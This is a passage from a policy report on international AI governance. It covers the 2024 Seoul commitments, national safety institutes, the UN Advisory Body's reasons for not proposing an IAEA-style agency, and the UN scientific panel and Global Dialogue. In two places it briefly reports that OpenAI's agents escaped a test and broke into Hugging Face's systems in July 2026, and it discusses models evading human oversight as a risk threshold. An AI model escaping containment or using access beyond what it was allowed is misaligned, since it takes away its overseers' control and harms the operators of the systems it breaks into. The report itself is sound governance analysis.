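Britain and South Korea held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. A few days earlier, Bengio's team had published its interim report, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The experts set out their common ground and their disagreements, especially over how fast AI would advance and how likely people were to lose control of it.

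Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it would test whether a model had reached them. It promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Zhipu AI of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, so the commitments extended to countries that the testing agreement at Bletchley had not covered.

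The companies had in effect promised to carry out an agency's strongest function themselves. Each developer would choose the threshold, test its own models, judge the results and decide whether to stop. The companies said they would take account of governments' views and might involve outside evaluators, but nobody else could order a halt.

Governments promised less. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work together to identify thresholds for severe risk, and aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. Their examples of such risk were a model that substantially helped someone make or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model able to evade human oversight. They did not set any thresholds or say what would happen if a model crossed one. China attended but did not sign.

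LBC's *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says* (2024) reported that a smaller group of ten countries and the EU had agreed to link their safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They planned to share research, develop common testing methods and help other countries take part. Several institutes first tested the same Meta model to find out how differences in method affected their results. If two institutes cannot get the same result from the same model, an international inspectorate would struggle to prove that a developer had broken a rule.

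### The substitutes compared with an agency

| Function | What existed by the end of 2024 | What an IAEA-style agency could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Bengio's report | A permanent staff and a fixed mandate |
| Convening states | Summits by invitation | Open membership; meetings triggered by a capability threshold |
| Setting standards | G7 code; shared methods in the network; EU law | Common rules beyond the EU |
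| Collecting incident reports | Voluntary sharing; an EU duty due to start in 2025 | A duty on developers in every member state |
| Testing models | National institutes, with companies' consent | A right of access |
| Inspecting sites | No international arrangement; US reporting on large clusters | Visits to check what operators declare |
| Restricting or halting development | Companies' promises; EU market powers due in 2026 | Orders that apply outside the EU, if states granted the power |

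The case for these arrangements was that governments could start at once. Britain had people testing models within months, and Bengio's interim report took about half a year, whereas the UN Advisory Body had allowed three years for verification. The institutes could also hire specialists and use their own countries' intelligence on weapons. What they learned could support a stronger body later, and the British government wrote that its institute would lay the foundations for "technically grounded international governance".

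Rodda's question about consent remained, however. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the British institute access to new models before release. But in August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. Voluntary testing could therefore work, after a delay of about a year, if a company agreed to it, but it provided no way to deal with a company that refused.

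Membership was also a weakness. Most of the world's states had no seat at Bletchley or in the network, and developing countries complained about this at the UN. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called the summit a very good idea, well carried out, but acknowledged legitimate concerns about the dominance of great powers and very rich companies. Leaving out the countries most likely to disagree let a small group move faster, but it also meant the group could not make rules for those countries.

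National arrangements also depended on whoever was in office. The American reporting duties rested on an executive order, which President Donald Trump revoked on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. A treaty is usually harder to undo, though a state can leave one, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the IAEA in 1994 during a dispute over inspections.

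## Why the UN advisory body did not recommend an agency

Guterres promised an Advisory Body on AI in June 2023 and convened it on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit. While Britain and the United States set up their institutes, it spent a year considering the wider question of what the UN should do about AI. Its terms of reference allowed it to make detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency, but in September 2024 its members decided not to recommend one, at least for the time being.

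### The members and their instructions

Guterres chose 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. The body's two chairs were James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Carme Artigas, who was Spain's secretary of state for AI when the body began work. Other members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI; Natasha Crampton of Microsoft; and Yi Zeng, who had addressed the Security Council that July. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, was also a member, and he headed the office that supplied the body's staff.

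The members' instructions probably explain the outcome better than the presence of company executives does, since OpenAI had itself proposed an agency five months before the body first met. Members had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect UN structures as well as "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". These instructions allowed them to recommend an agency but favoured better coordination of what already existed.

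The decision also doesn't mean that every member opposed an agency. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, describes its text as a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full.

### The interim report of December 2023

The body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, less than two months after it first met. Besides the fifteen tasks with their timetable, the members set out seven broader functions and ranked them by "institutional hardness", meaning roughly how much authority each would require. From softest to hardest, with the kind of body each would need, they were:

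1. Scanning for new risks and building scientific consensus. A panel of scientists could do this.
2. Making national rules compatible with each other and with international norms. Regular meetings of governments might be enough.
3. Harmonising standards and methods of managing risk. Standards organisations already do much of this work, though nobody coordinates them.
4. Helping countries develop and use AI, including through rules on liability and on training and testing models across borders. Governments could agree on these among themselves.
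5. Sharing data, computing power and skilled people for the UN's development goals. This needs a fund or a network.
6. Monitoring risks, reporting and reviewing each other's conduct, and coordinating the response to emergencies. Governments can review each other without an agency, but an emergency service needs permanent staff and a right to information.
7. Developing binding norms and holding states and companies to them. This would need a treaty and some body to check compliance, so it is the function closest to the IAEA's safeguards.

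Only the last function, and perhaps part of the sixth, therefore requires an agency with powers to verify. The UN AI Advisory Body (2023) nevertheless announced the report as a list of tasks for "a potential institution", which suggested that an agency was still a serious possibility. The members set out to settle the functions before choosing the form of the institution.

The advisory body then asked for comments and received written submissions from more than 150 organisations and 100 individuals. Over 500 experts also took part in 18 specialised discussions, which the members called "deep dives". Most of the feedback confirmed that the functions were needed, according to paragraph 49 of the final report. In paragraph 50, the members reported two reservations about the harder functions. States would first have to accept treaty obligations, and nobody had yet made the case for an institution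 to enforce them. Some of those consulted disagreed and wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth" (Box 7).

### The seven recommendations of September 2024

The advisory body published its final report on 19 September 2024, just before a UN summit on the future of international cooperation. It recommended an independent scientific panel that would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities and risks, with extra reports when new dangers emerged. It also recommended a twice-yearly policy dialogue, where governments could compare their rules and share information about serious incidents, and a standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions and look for gaps in standards.

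Three more recommendations addressed unequal access to AI. A network of training centres would teach officials and researchers and lend them computing power. A global fund would help countries that could not otherwise afford computing power, data or expertise. A data framework would set common principles for the data that developers use to train models. Finally, the members proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support all this work.

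None of these bodies would have authority over a developer. If criminals used a new model to shut down hospital networks in four countries, any of those governments could describe the attack at the next dialogue, and the panel could write a special report on models of that kind. But neither the panel nor the AI office could make the developer share its safety tests.

Each of the first five functions in the interim report had at least one matching recommendation. The sixth was reduced mostly to the voluntary sharing of incidents, and the seventh had no recommendation. The members moved monitoring, verification and enforcement into a separate discussion of what states might need later.

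The members did support binding law on autonomous weapons. In Box 3 they urged states to act on a call by Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross for a treaty by 2026, and they wanted clear prohibitions, including on the use of AI to select and attack targets by itself. For civilian AI, they thought the groundwork was missing. Standards organisations had adopted 117 AI standards by June 2024 but still had no agreed definitions of basic terms such as "safety" and "fairness", so an inspector checking whether a model was safe would first have had to choose a definition.

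### The reasoning about an agency

In paragraph 181, the members wrote that their consultations had convinced them the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far". They had also found that governments did not yet have "much appetite" for an expensive new organisation. In paragraph 182, they added that they had concentrated on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

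Those reasons are separate because a government may not want to pay for an agency even when the case for one is good. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI did not say which reason weighed more or name any governments that had objected.

The longer argument, on institutional models, is in paragraphs 190 to 210. The members begin by writing that they had met people who expected boundless opportunities from AI and others who feared human extinction, and that they did not know who was right. They therefore based their recommendations on near-term risks and opportunities, and chose a network of light institutions because large ones are hard to build. They wrote in paragraph 192 that "such calculations will change" if the risks became more acute. The executive summary makes the same point less firmly, with "may" instead of "will".

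In the section of its report headed "An international AI agency?", which starts at paragraph 195, the UN advisory body considered what a stronger institution might look like and compared AI with other technologies that governments already control.

| Precedent | What the members took from it | Where they thought it differed from AI | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Controls grew in stages, from 1899 to the convention of 1993 | No difference stated | 196 |
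| Limits on gene-splicing research in 1975 | The riskier the experiment, the stricter the containment | No difference stated | 197 |
| IAEA | Access to peaceful technology in return for guarantees against weapons | AI does not depend on a few specific materials, and companies as well as states control it | 200–201 |
| CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory | Countries can pool money, talent and equipment | AI needs a more distributed approach than basic physics | 202 |
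| The UN's civil aviation and shipping agencies | National regulators can apply international rules | Civilian and military uses of AI are hard to separate | 203 |
| The Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force | Governments can manage shared risks without a treaty | No difference stated | 204 |

The IAEA comparison took up the most space. The members accepted that nuclear history supports having an agency as well as rules, because "good norms are necessary but not sufficient". But nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expected AI-based weapons to be neither. An agency that looked for AI the way the IAEA looks for uranium would have far too much to search.

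This is a good argument against an agency that would supervise all AI. It is weaker against one limited to frontier AI, which is what OpenAI had proposed, because an authority could find the largest projects by their use of chips and electricity. The members observed in a footnote to paragraph 68 that any given AI system gets cheaper with time while the most advanced systems get more expensive, and that the advanced ones were "arguably the most important to control". They did not return to this point when they discussed the IAEA, and paragraph 201 does not cover tracking computing power.

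In paragraph 205 they conceded that some global mechanism might "eventually" become essential if states wanted enforceable red lines, meaning things that nobody may do with AI. Paragraph 207 gives three developments that could justify one:

- Developers might be about to build AI systems that nobody can control or contain.
- Someone might deploy systems that investigators cannot trace back to a person, company or state.
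- AI systems might show signs of superintelligence, which the members did not see in the systems of 2024.

Until then, the scientific panel could commission research on whether the world was nearing such a point, and governments could report incidents to each other through the dialogue. Member states would decide whether to start formal negotiations.

Paragraph 209 lists what the agency might do. The list includes functions suggested by the comparison with the IAEA, such as standards, verification and help with peaceful uses, but also coordinating emergency responses and remedies for people harmed in accidents. The agency's monitoring would concentrate on systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights. The members did not propose that it license models or stop training runs. They had mentioned enforcement powers in paragraph 195 but did not describe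 any penalties.

The plan has a timing problem, which the members partly recognised. In paragraph 206 they warned that a response might come too late if the world waited for a threat to emerge. But their interim report had estimated that verification and enforcement would take 36 months to set up, which would be a long wait given the developments described in paragraph 207. An early warning from the panel would help only if governments started building the agency based on a forecast.

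They also did not define the thresholds in paragraph 207 or assign anyone to declare that one had been crossed, so the paragraph offers no way to settle a dispute over whether a condition has been met. After OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026, one government could have argued that the first condition now applied, and another that a single escape from a test did not make the agents uncontainable.

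### The survey of experts

Annex E contains a survey that Gill's office ran for the Advisory Body from 13 to 25 May 2024. His staff drew up the list of experts from their own and the members' contacts, including people who had taken part in the deep dives. They kept adding names while the survey was open, particularly from regions often neglected in international discussions of AI. 348 people from 68 countries answered. Half were nationals of the UN's Western group of countries, and 127 said they had technical expertise in training or developing AI.

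Of those who answered, 74% expected technical change in AI to speed up over the next 18 months, and 89% expected its use to spread faster. Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in that time. Respondents also rated each of fourteen kinds of harm. The table shows the four that worried the most people and the two that worried the fewest.

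| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality caused by unequal control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of human control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

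At first sight, the figures fit the decision not to recommend an agency. Loss of control, the subject of the first condition in paragraph 207, ranked near the bottom. Disinformation and inequality ranked near the top, and inspectors could do little about either by testing models or visiting data centres.

The survey is still little help in judging whether the decision was right. Its questions were about risks and trends, and the paragraphs on a possible agency do not cite the answers. The experts were also selected, mostly from people whom Gill's office or the members already knew. The survey's 18-month outlook was short, given that an agency might take 36 months to build. An expert who was not worried about losing control of AI before the end of 2025 could also have wanted governments to start preparing for it in 2024.

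Opinions also differed by region. On a scale from 1 to 5, concern about unintended autonomous actions averaged 2.95 among nationals of the Western group and 3.28 among everyone else. This suggests that worry about loss of control is not limited to rich countries, though it does not show that people outside the West wanted inspectors.

### Did the body settle for what states would accept?

According to ABC News, Gill told reporters at the launch in New York that an agency was not needed for now but might be later, and that the members wanted the possibility studied. None of the seven recommendations includes such a study. The report mentions one only in paragraph 208, as something the panel might be asked to commission.

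Guterres fully supported the recommendations, although he had said the year before that he would favour an agency. He had always left the choice to member states, so he may not have changed his mind.

Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human-rights organisation that had worked closely with the Advisory Body, complained in its paper *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) that the body's members had abandoned the principle of "form follows function". In December 2023 they had seemed ready to work out what the world needed and then design institutions to provide it. Nine months later they were filling gaps between existing initiatives, which GPD called a "plug-in" approach. GPD doubted that these additions would achieve the intended results and feared that they could become irrelevant in a crowded field.

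GPD objected to the order of the argument, but it did not ask for an IAEA-style agency. It worried about putting too much into the one new office the members had proposed, because a central office might be less open to outside groups than the UN's scattered forums. Supporters of an agency can still use GPD's objection to the order, because compliance was the function that was weakened most when the members turned from needs to gaps.

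Paragraphs 181 and 182 support the charge that the body based its recommendations on what states would accept. The members gave governments' lack of enthusiasm for an agency as a reason, and limited themselves to what the UN could do in a year. In paragraph 214 they recalled wondering whether to be pragmatic or "aim high with lofty ambition", and claimed to have done both, though on the agency, at least, they were pragmatic.

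The advisory body also had a non-political reason for not recommending an agency. In Box 16, on the lessons of earlier institutions, it argued that governments need a shared scientific understanding of a problem before they can agree on a response, and gave the UN's climate panel as the example. This argument is convincing for verification, because in 2024 the national institutes were still working out common testing methods.

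The members also gave priority to building countries' capacity. Most countries have few people who could assess a frontier model, so a handful of governments would have supplied nearly all the expertise for an agency created at once. Training and shared computing power would let more countries take part. GPD disagreed with that order and wanted the UN to build its own capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards before it gave countries easier access to the technology.

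Putting capacity first could also leave governments with less to offer later, when they want other states to accept inspection. The nuclear bargain made access conditional on guarantees, but a global fund might give out computing power without such conditions. In paragraph 205, the members suggested that shared research and benefits could one day form part of a bargain over red lines, but they did not attach any conditions to the fund.

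Governments accepted part of the plan within days, agreeing in the Global Digital Compact on 22 September to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue. A recommendation for an inspectorate would almost certainly have fared worse, given what the members had heard about governments' willingness to accept one. It might still have put the idea on the agenda for later talks.

### Chesterman and Hall's case for an agency in 2026

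In July 2026 Wendy Hall, a former member of the Advisory Body, argued that the time for an agency had come. Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, wrote an article for the *Straits Times* with Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore. Both say they were involved in the body's work, though only Hall is on its list of members. Their article, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), called for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It was published on 6 July, as governments gathered in Geneva for the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue.

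They gave four reasons. AI was advancing faster than governments could pass laws or hire regulators. National rules were diverging even though the companies and the harm they might cause crossed borders, and most states would import rules that others had written. Leading companies asked for trust while resisting outside scrutiny and liability. Without deliberate action, the gap between countries that shape AI and countries that only use it would widen.

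Most of this was already true in 2024, and the Advisory Body had made several of the same points. Chesterman and Hall thought the evidence had grown stronger, citing AI agents that act on their own, new hacking abilities, security weaknesses found around the world and signs of disruption in the labour market. They argued, in terms close to paragraph 206, that building institutions before a disaster is nearly always cheaper than repairing the damage, and that a government that waits for the first AI crisis will "already have failed". They did not claim that any of the conditions in paragraph 207 had been met.

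The proposed agency would keep a global base of evidence and support common standards for testing models, reporting incidents and monitoring. It would help governments train regulators and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. It could give the network of national AI institutes a "global home", so that countries without their own institute could benefit from the network's testing.

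The agency Chesterman and Hall described would be weaker than the one the Advisory Body had outlined in paragraph 209. They did not ask for inspectors, a right of access to models or powers to verify compliance. By this report's definitions, they qualified the idea of an IAEA-style agency, although they called for an agency by name and said it was urgent. One can agree with them and also with the Advisory Body's judgement that the case for an enforcement agency had not been made.

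Chesterman and Hall differed from the advisory body mainly on how to begin. The body's members had treated governments' lack of interest as a reason to wait. Chesterman and Hall proposed starting with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies, which could set up the agency without a universal treaty and gain legitimacy as it grew. They named Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as possible founders. They wrote that the United States and China would be indispensable in the long run but should not be able to delay the agency's creation.

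Such a coalition could do most of the work they described. It could pool the results of national tests, train regulators and publish evidence without permission from the United States or China. It would have more trouble getting information about frontier risks, because most of the companies that have it are American or Chinese. If their governments did not take part, the agency would depend on what those companies chose to tell it.

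## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

On 22 September 2024, within three days of the Advisory Body's final report, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. In it, governments agreed to create the first two bodies the report had recommended, a panel of scientists and a regular dialogue on AI policy. Diplomats had been arguing over the compact's AI section since April.

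### The AI section of the Compact

The first draft of the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, dated 1 April 2024, proposed a panel that would report every six months and give "early warning" when necessary. It also proposed an annual dialogue among experts, including staff of national AI safety institutes, who would promote safety standards developed through the AI summits. Guterres would set up a fund for AI with a target of $100 million. The draft recognised a "central role" for the UN in supporting international AI governance but contained nothing on verification.

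The Biden administration thought that even these plans went too far. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, described a confidential paper that American diplomats sent to other governments. The paper called all proposals for new UN panels, funds and mechanisms on AI "premature". It argued that a scientific panel might be counterproductive if it failed to reach consensus on technical questions. It also argued that existing agencies could do the work. For example, the Food and Agriculture Organization could study how AI affects food security. The administration had not opposed a new UN entity in its main public texts, but in private it resisted bodies that would perform only an agency's two weakest functions.

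China wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, but through a process that member states controlled and that respected their sovereignty. An IAEA-style agency was hardly an issue in these talks. Lynch reported that the Advisory Body had already conceded months before its final report that pursuing one would be premature.

The diplomats leading the talks tried to settle the text by a silence procedure, under which a draft stands unless a government objects before a deadline. Governments objected twice that summer. Fiona Alexander, a former US official, wrote for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the first objections came from the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Europe, partly because of the AI proposals. She criticized the proposals herself, calling them a UN "power grab".

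In late August, Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India raised objections to the next draft, according to the analyst Javier Surasky (2024). The disputed paragraphs included those that created the panel and the dialogue. But Surasky does not say which country made each objection, and much of his list concerns older disputes about human rights and the role of non-state groups. Any of the six might have accepted the panel and objected to something else.

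Despite these objections, the Compact committed governments to creating both the panel and the dialogue. The August draft left their role and design to a later negotiation and replaced the $100 million fund with a request that Guterres suggest ways to raise voluntary funding.

### How resolution 79/325 took shape

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the design, which lasted from January to August 2025. Their first draft would have split the panel into two groups, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Guterres would have appointed 20 experts to direct the work, and the General Assembly would have elected 40 advisers to contribute to it.

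The May draft proposed a single 40-member panel and a new "Plenary on AI", according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The Plenary would have been a subsidiary of the General Assembly where governments met twice a year to discuss the panel's work. It would have given states a standing body on AI that they could strengthen later, though it would have had none of the powers of the IAEA's Board of Governors. The UN's second revision (2025) dropped the Plenary.

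Negotiators also changed their minds several times about what the Dialogue should lead to.

| Text | Planned result, beyond a summary by the co-chairs |
|---|---|
| First draft, March 2025 | None |
| First revision, May | A declaration on AI governance for the General Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, June | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact |
| Third revision | A resolution on AI governance |
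| Fourth revision, July | A declaration negotiated between governments |
| Adopted text, August | "Common understandings" reached through consultations |

CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes this paragraph as the main change in July. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors in charge, called that text the final draft and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The Assembly adopted a different text on 26 August, which suggests that at least one government objected.

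A declaration under the UN's fourth revision (2025) would not have been binding, but governments would have had to agree on its wording. Any government that wanted verification could have proposed a sentence on it and seen who objected. Consultations on "common understandings" can end in a much vaguer text.

Some changes made the panel stronger. The second revision only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the adopted text requires them to. The panel's co-chairs can also report to the Assembly twice a year instead of once. In June, between two of the drafts, Global Partners Digital raised serious concerns in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) about whether the two bodies would provide a transparent and effective approach.

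### What the panel and the Dialogue can do

The final terms are in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

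The panel must publish one summary report a year and can add shorter briefs on particular themes. The resolution limits this work in four ways:

- The panel reviews existing research. It has no right to test a model or to demand records from a company.
- Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe the effects of a policy without telling governments to adopt it.
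- It cannot deal with military uses of AI.
- It has no new budget. The Secretary-General supports it from existing resources, and anyone else who wants to help can make a voluntary contribution.

The third limit sets the panel apart from the IAEA. IAEA inspectors check whether civilian nuclear material is being diverted to military use, whereas the UN's AI panel may study only non-military uses of AI, even though the same model can write software for a hospital and find weaknesses in an enemy's power grid.

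The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN conference. Governments, companies, scientists and civil society groups discuss subjects including safe AI, human oversight, human rights and help for developing countries, and the co-chairs then write a summary. The resolution does not give the Dialogue the power to adopt rules or to require a government or company to answer questions.

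### The vote on the panel's members

The United States let the Assembly adopt the resolution creating the panel without a vote, but it opposed the appointment of the panel's members. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 people Guterres had recommended. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the UN record of the meeting.

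The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. She said the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she criticised the panel's selection as not transparent. Ukraine abstained because one of the members, Andrei Neznamov, is Russian. The Associated Press reported no reasons from Paraguay or Tunisia.

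The resolution gives the panel no authority, so Lovelace's complaint about authority makes more sense as an objection to what the panel might lead to. The UN had published part of the selection process. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that his office had chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office. The list of members included two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two Chinese experts, Song Haitao and Wang Jian.

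The 117 votes in favour of the panel do not show support for an agency. Russia voted for the panel, although it had told the Security Council in 2023 that it opposed any supranational oversight of AI. The two positions are consistent because the panel only reviews research and does not oversee anyone. China and most American allies also voted in favour. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

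Eight days later, at an AI summit in New Delhi, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The same morning, Guterres said that the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality" (AFP, 2026), which goes far beyond its mandate to summarise research.

### The first Global Dialogue, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) described it as the first international meeting on AI to bring together all 193 UN member states with companies, scientists and civil society.

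The organisers had spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. Only governments can create an agency, and as a group they were asking the UN for something else. A government that puts capacity first may still want inspectors, but it is less likely to use its influence to get them.

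Guterres made the broadest case for stronger institutions. He called for a global system of governance and warned against letting the world "vibe-code" humanity's future. Vibe-coding means telling an AI roughly what software one wants and accepting the result. His specific requests, none of which would require an inspector of frontier models, were for controls on autonomous weapons, a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030.

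The United States, which had voted against the panel, took part in Geneva at a lower level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, promoted faster adoption of AI and spoke about economic growth and protecting liberty. The EU supported the panel's work. Roberto Viola of the European Commission called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

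The meeting produced no declaration or treaty text. Resolution 79/325 called for only one document from it, a summary by the co-chairs. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs said that putting human rights into AI governance would take practical measures, not just new declarations.

On 23 July a group of AI policy specialists discussed the results in private. Several were fairly positive and thought governments from developing countries had their first real chance to shape global AI policy. Others found the discussion abstract and saw no clear next step, partly because the UN was about to change its leadership.

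### The panel's first findings

The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report to the Dialogue. Bengio had also led the report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The UN report covered more subjects than the Bletchley report, including the economy, culture, human rights and children.

It found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. An inspection agency could therefore cover about 90% of this computing power by agreement with those two governments, but only about 10% without them.

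The panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling agents lagged behind. It said that governments need evidence to act on, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The Advisory Body had used similar reasoning in 2024 when it warned against waiting for a threat to emerge. The panel, however, drew no conclusion about institutions. Its co-chairs chose not to recommend any policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

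Tanner and colleagues listed three briefs to follow, on the environment, child safety, and how well different methods of governance work. Before releasing any of these, the panel published a brief on 21 September 2026 about AI agents and the loss of human control. It came two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

The Advisory Body listed AI that nobody can control as one of three conditions for reconsidering an agency, so the brief bears on that question more directly than any of the three subjects on the panel's earlier list. But the panel has no mandate to decide that such a condition has been met, and it may not prescribe policy, so it could not recommend an agency even if all its members wanted one. Finland and Norway launched their call for an international institution on the same day, and it was for governments to connect the call with the brief.

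### Which functions the UN performs

The table compares the work of UN bodies with the seven functions of an agency.

| Function | UN body in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Scientific Panel | Access to unpublished company data; military uses |
| Convening states | Global Dialogue | Meetings called when a model crosses a capability threshold |
| Setting standards | Voluntary technical work, for example at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Common safety rules for frontier developers |
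| Collecting incident reports | None | A duty to report, and somebody to receive the reports |
| Testing models | None | Evaluators and a right of access |
| Inspecting sites | None | Inspectors and the consent of host states |
| Restricting or halting development | None | Authority over any developer |

The UN does the first two of the seven and a small part of the third. The ITU's work includes benchmarking (comparing models on common tests), but a developer can ignore the results.

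The Hugging Face incident happened in the same month as the Geneva meeting, but no rule required OpenAI to report it to the UN or required governments to meet about it. The panel could study whatever OpenAI and outside investigators chose to publish. The next Dialogue was due in May 2027, ten months later.

### First steps or a substitute?

Supporters of an agency can see the panel and the Dialogue as its beginning. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Advisory Body meant its policy dialogue to work towards a multilateral framework. Resolution 79/325 keeps part of that plan by requiring the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to consult governments on priorities for international AI governance. The results will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

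In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, written at New York University with funding from Norway, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) asked governments to build a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" over the first two Dialogues. The roadmap would include a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds above which developers must disclose information. It would also compare three possible bodies to coordinate AI governance: a council, a mechanism linking existing UN agencies, and an observatory. The agenda is ambitious for a two-day meeting, but none of the three bodies would be an inspectorate.

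Climate policy offers some support for starting with a scientific panel. The UN's climate panel began work in 1988, and states adopted a climate convention four years later. That convention relies mainly on countries' own reports of their emissions, so the precedent does not show that a scientific panel leads to inspections.

The American objections also fit the first-step reading, because concern about ceding authority to a body would make little sense if that body had no authority and could never gain any.

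The other reading is that governments created the two bodies to avoid creating anything stronger. The drafting history offers some support for this. The first draft of the Compact included six-monthly reports and an explicit duty to give early warning, but resolution 79/325 has neither. The standing Plenary appeared in only one draft, and a set of consultations replaced the negotiated declaration. A government that wanted to prepare for an agency would have had reason to defend all of these provisions.

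The future of the two bodies is also uncertain. Resolution 79/325 provides for a yearly Dialogue but sets locations only for 2026 and 2027, and it lets the Assembly decide at the review of the Compact whether either body should continue. Some of the specialists who met in July took this to mean that the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session. One of them thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

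So far, the panel is a more convincing first step towards an agency than the Dialogue. An agency would need a shared account of what frontier AI can do, and the panel has started to supply one, with support from Russia and China as well as Europe. In 2025 governments considered making the Dialogue a place to negotiate and decided against it, but the 2027 consultations will give them a chance to reconsider. If their agreed priorities include verification, the two bodies will have moved towards one of an agency's stronger functions for the first time.

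## Developing states and the non-proliferation model

The capacity-building that governments asked for in Geneva has an older model in the NPT, which gave states access to peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for accepting inspections. Some developing states think that bargain served them badly and do not want to repeat it with AI. Their statements are mostly about AI governance in general and seldom mention an agency, so their views on one have to be partly inferred. Five objections come up repeatedly.

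### A permanent lead

The NPT's 1967 cut-off date permanently fixed which states count as nuclear powers. India refused to join because the treaty divides states in this way, and its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, now claims a similar freedom in AI. On 26 September 2026 he told the General Assembly that each nation had the right to develop its own models, according to Business Standard's *Nations should shape own AI ecosystems, says EAM Jaishankar at UNGA*. The Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that in December he recalled a time when people expected to confine technology, control it and use it to build power.

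The leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, also warned in their July 2025 statement on AI governance that artificial general intelligence in the hands of a few could "create new forms of technological dependence". They claimed that every country has a right to develop AI, not only to use it.

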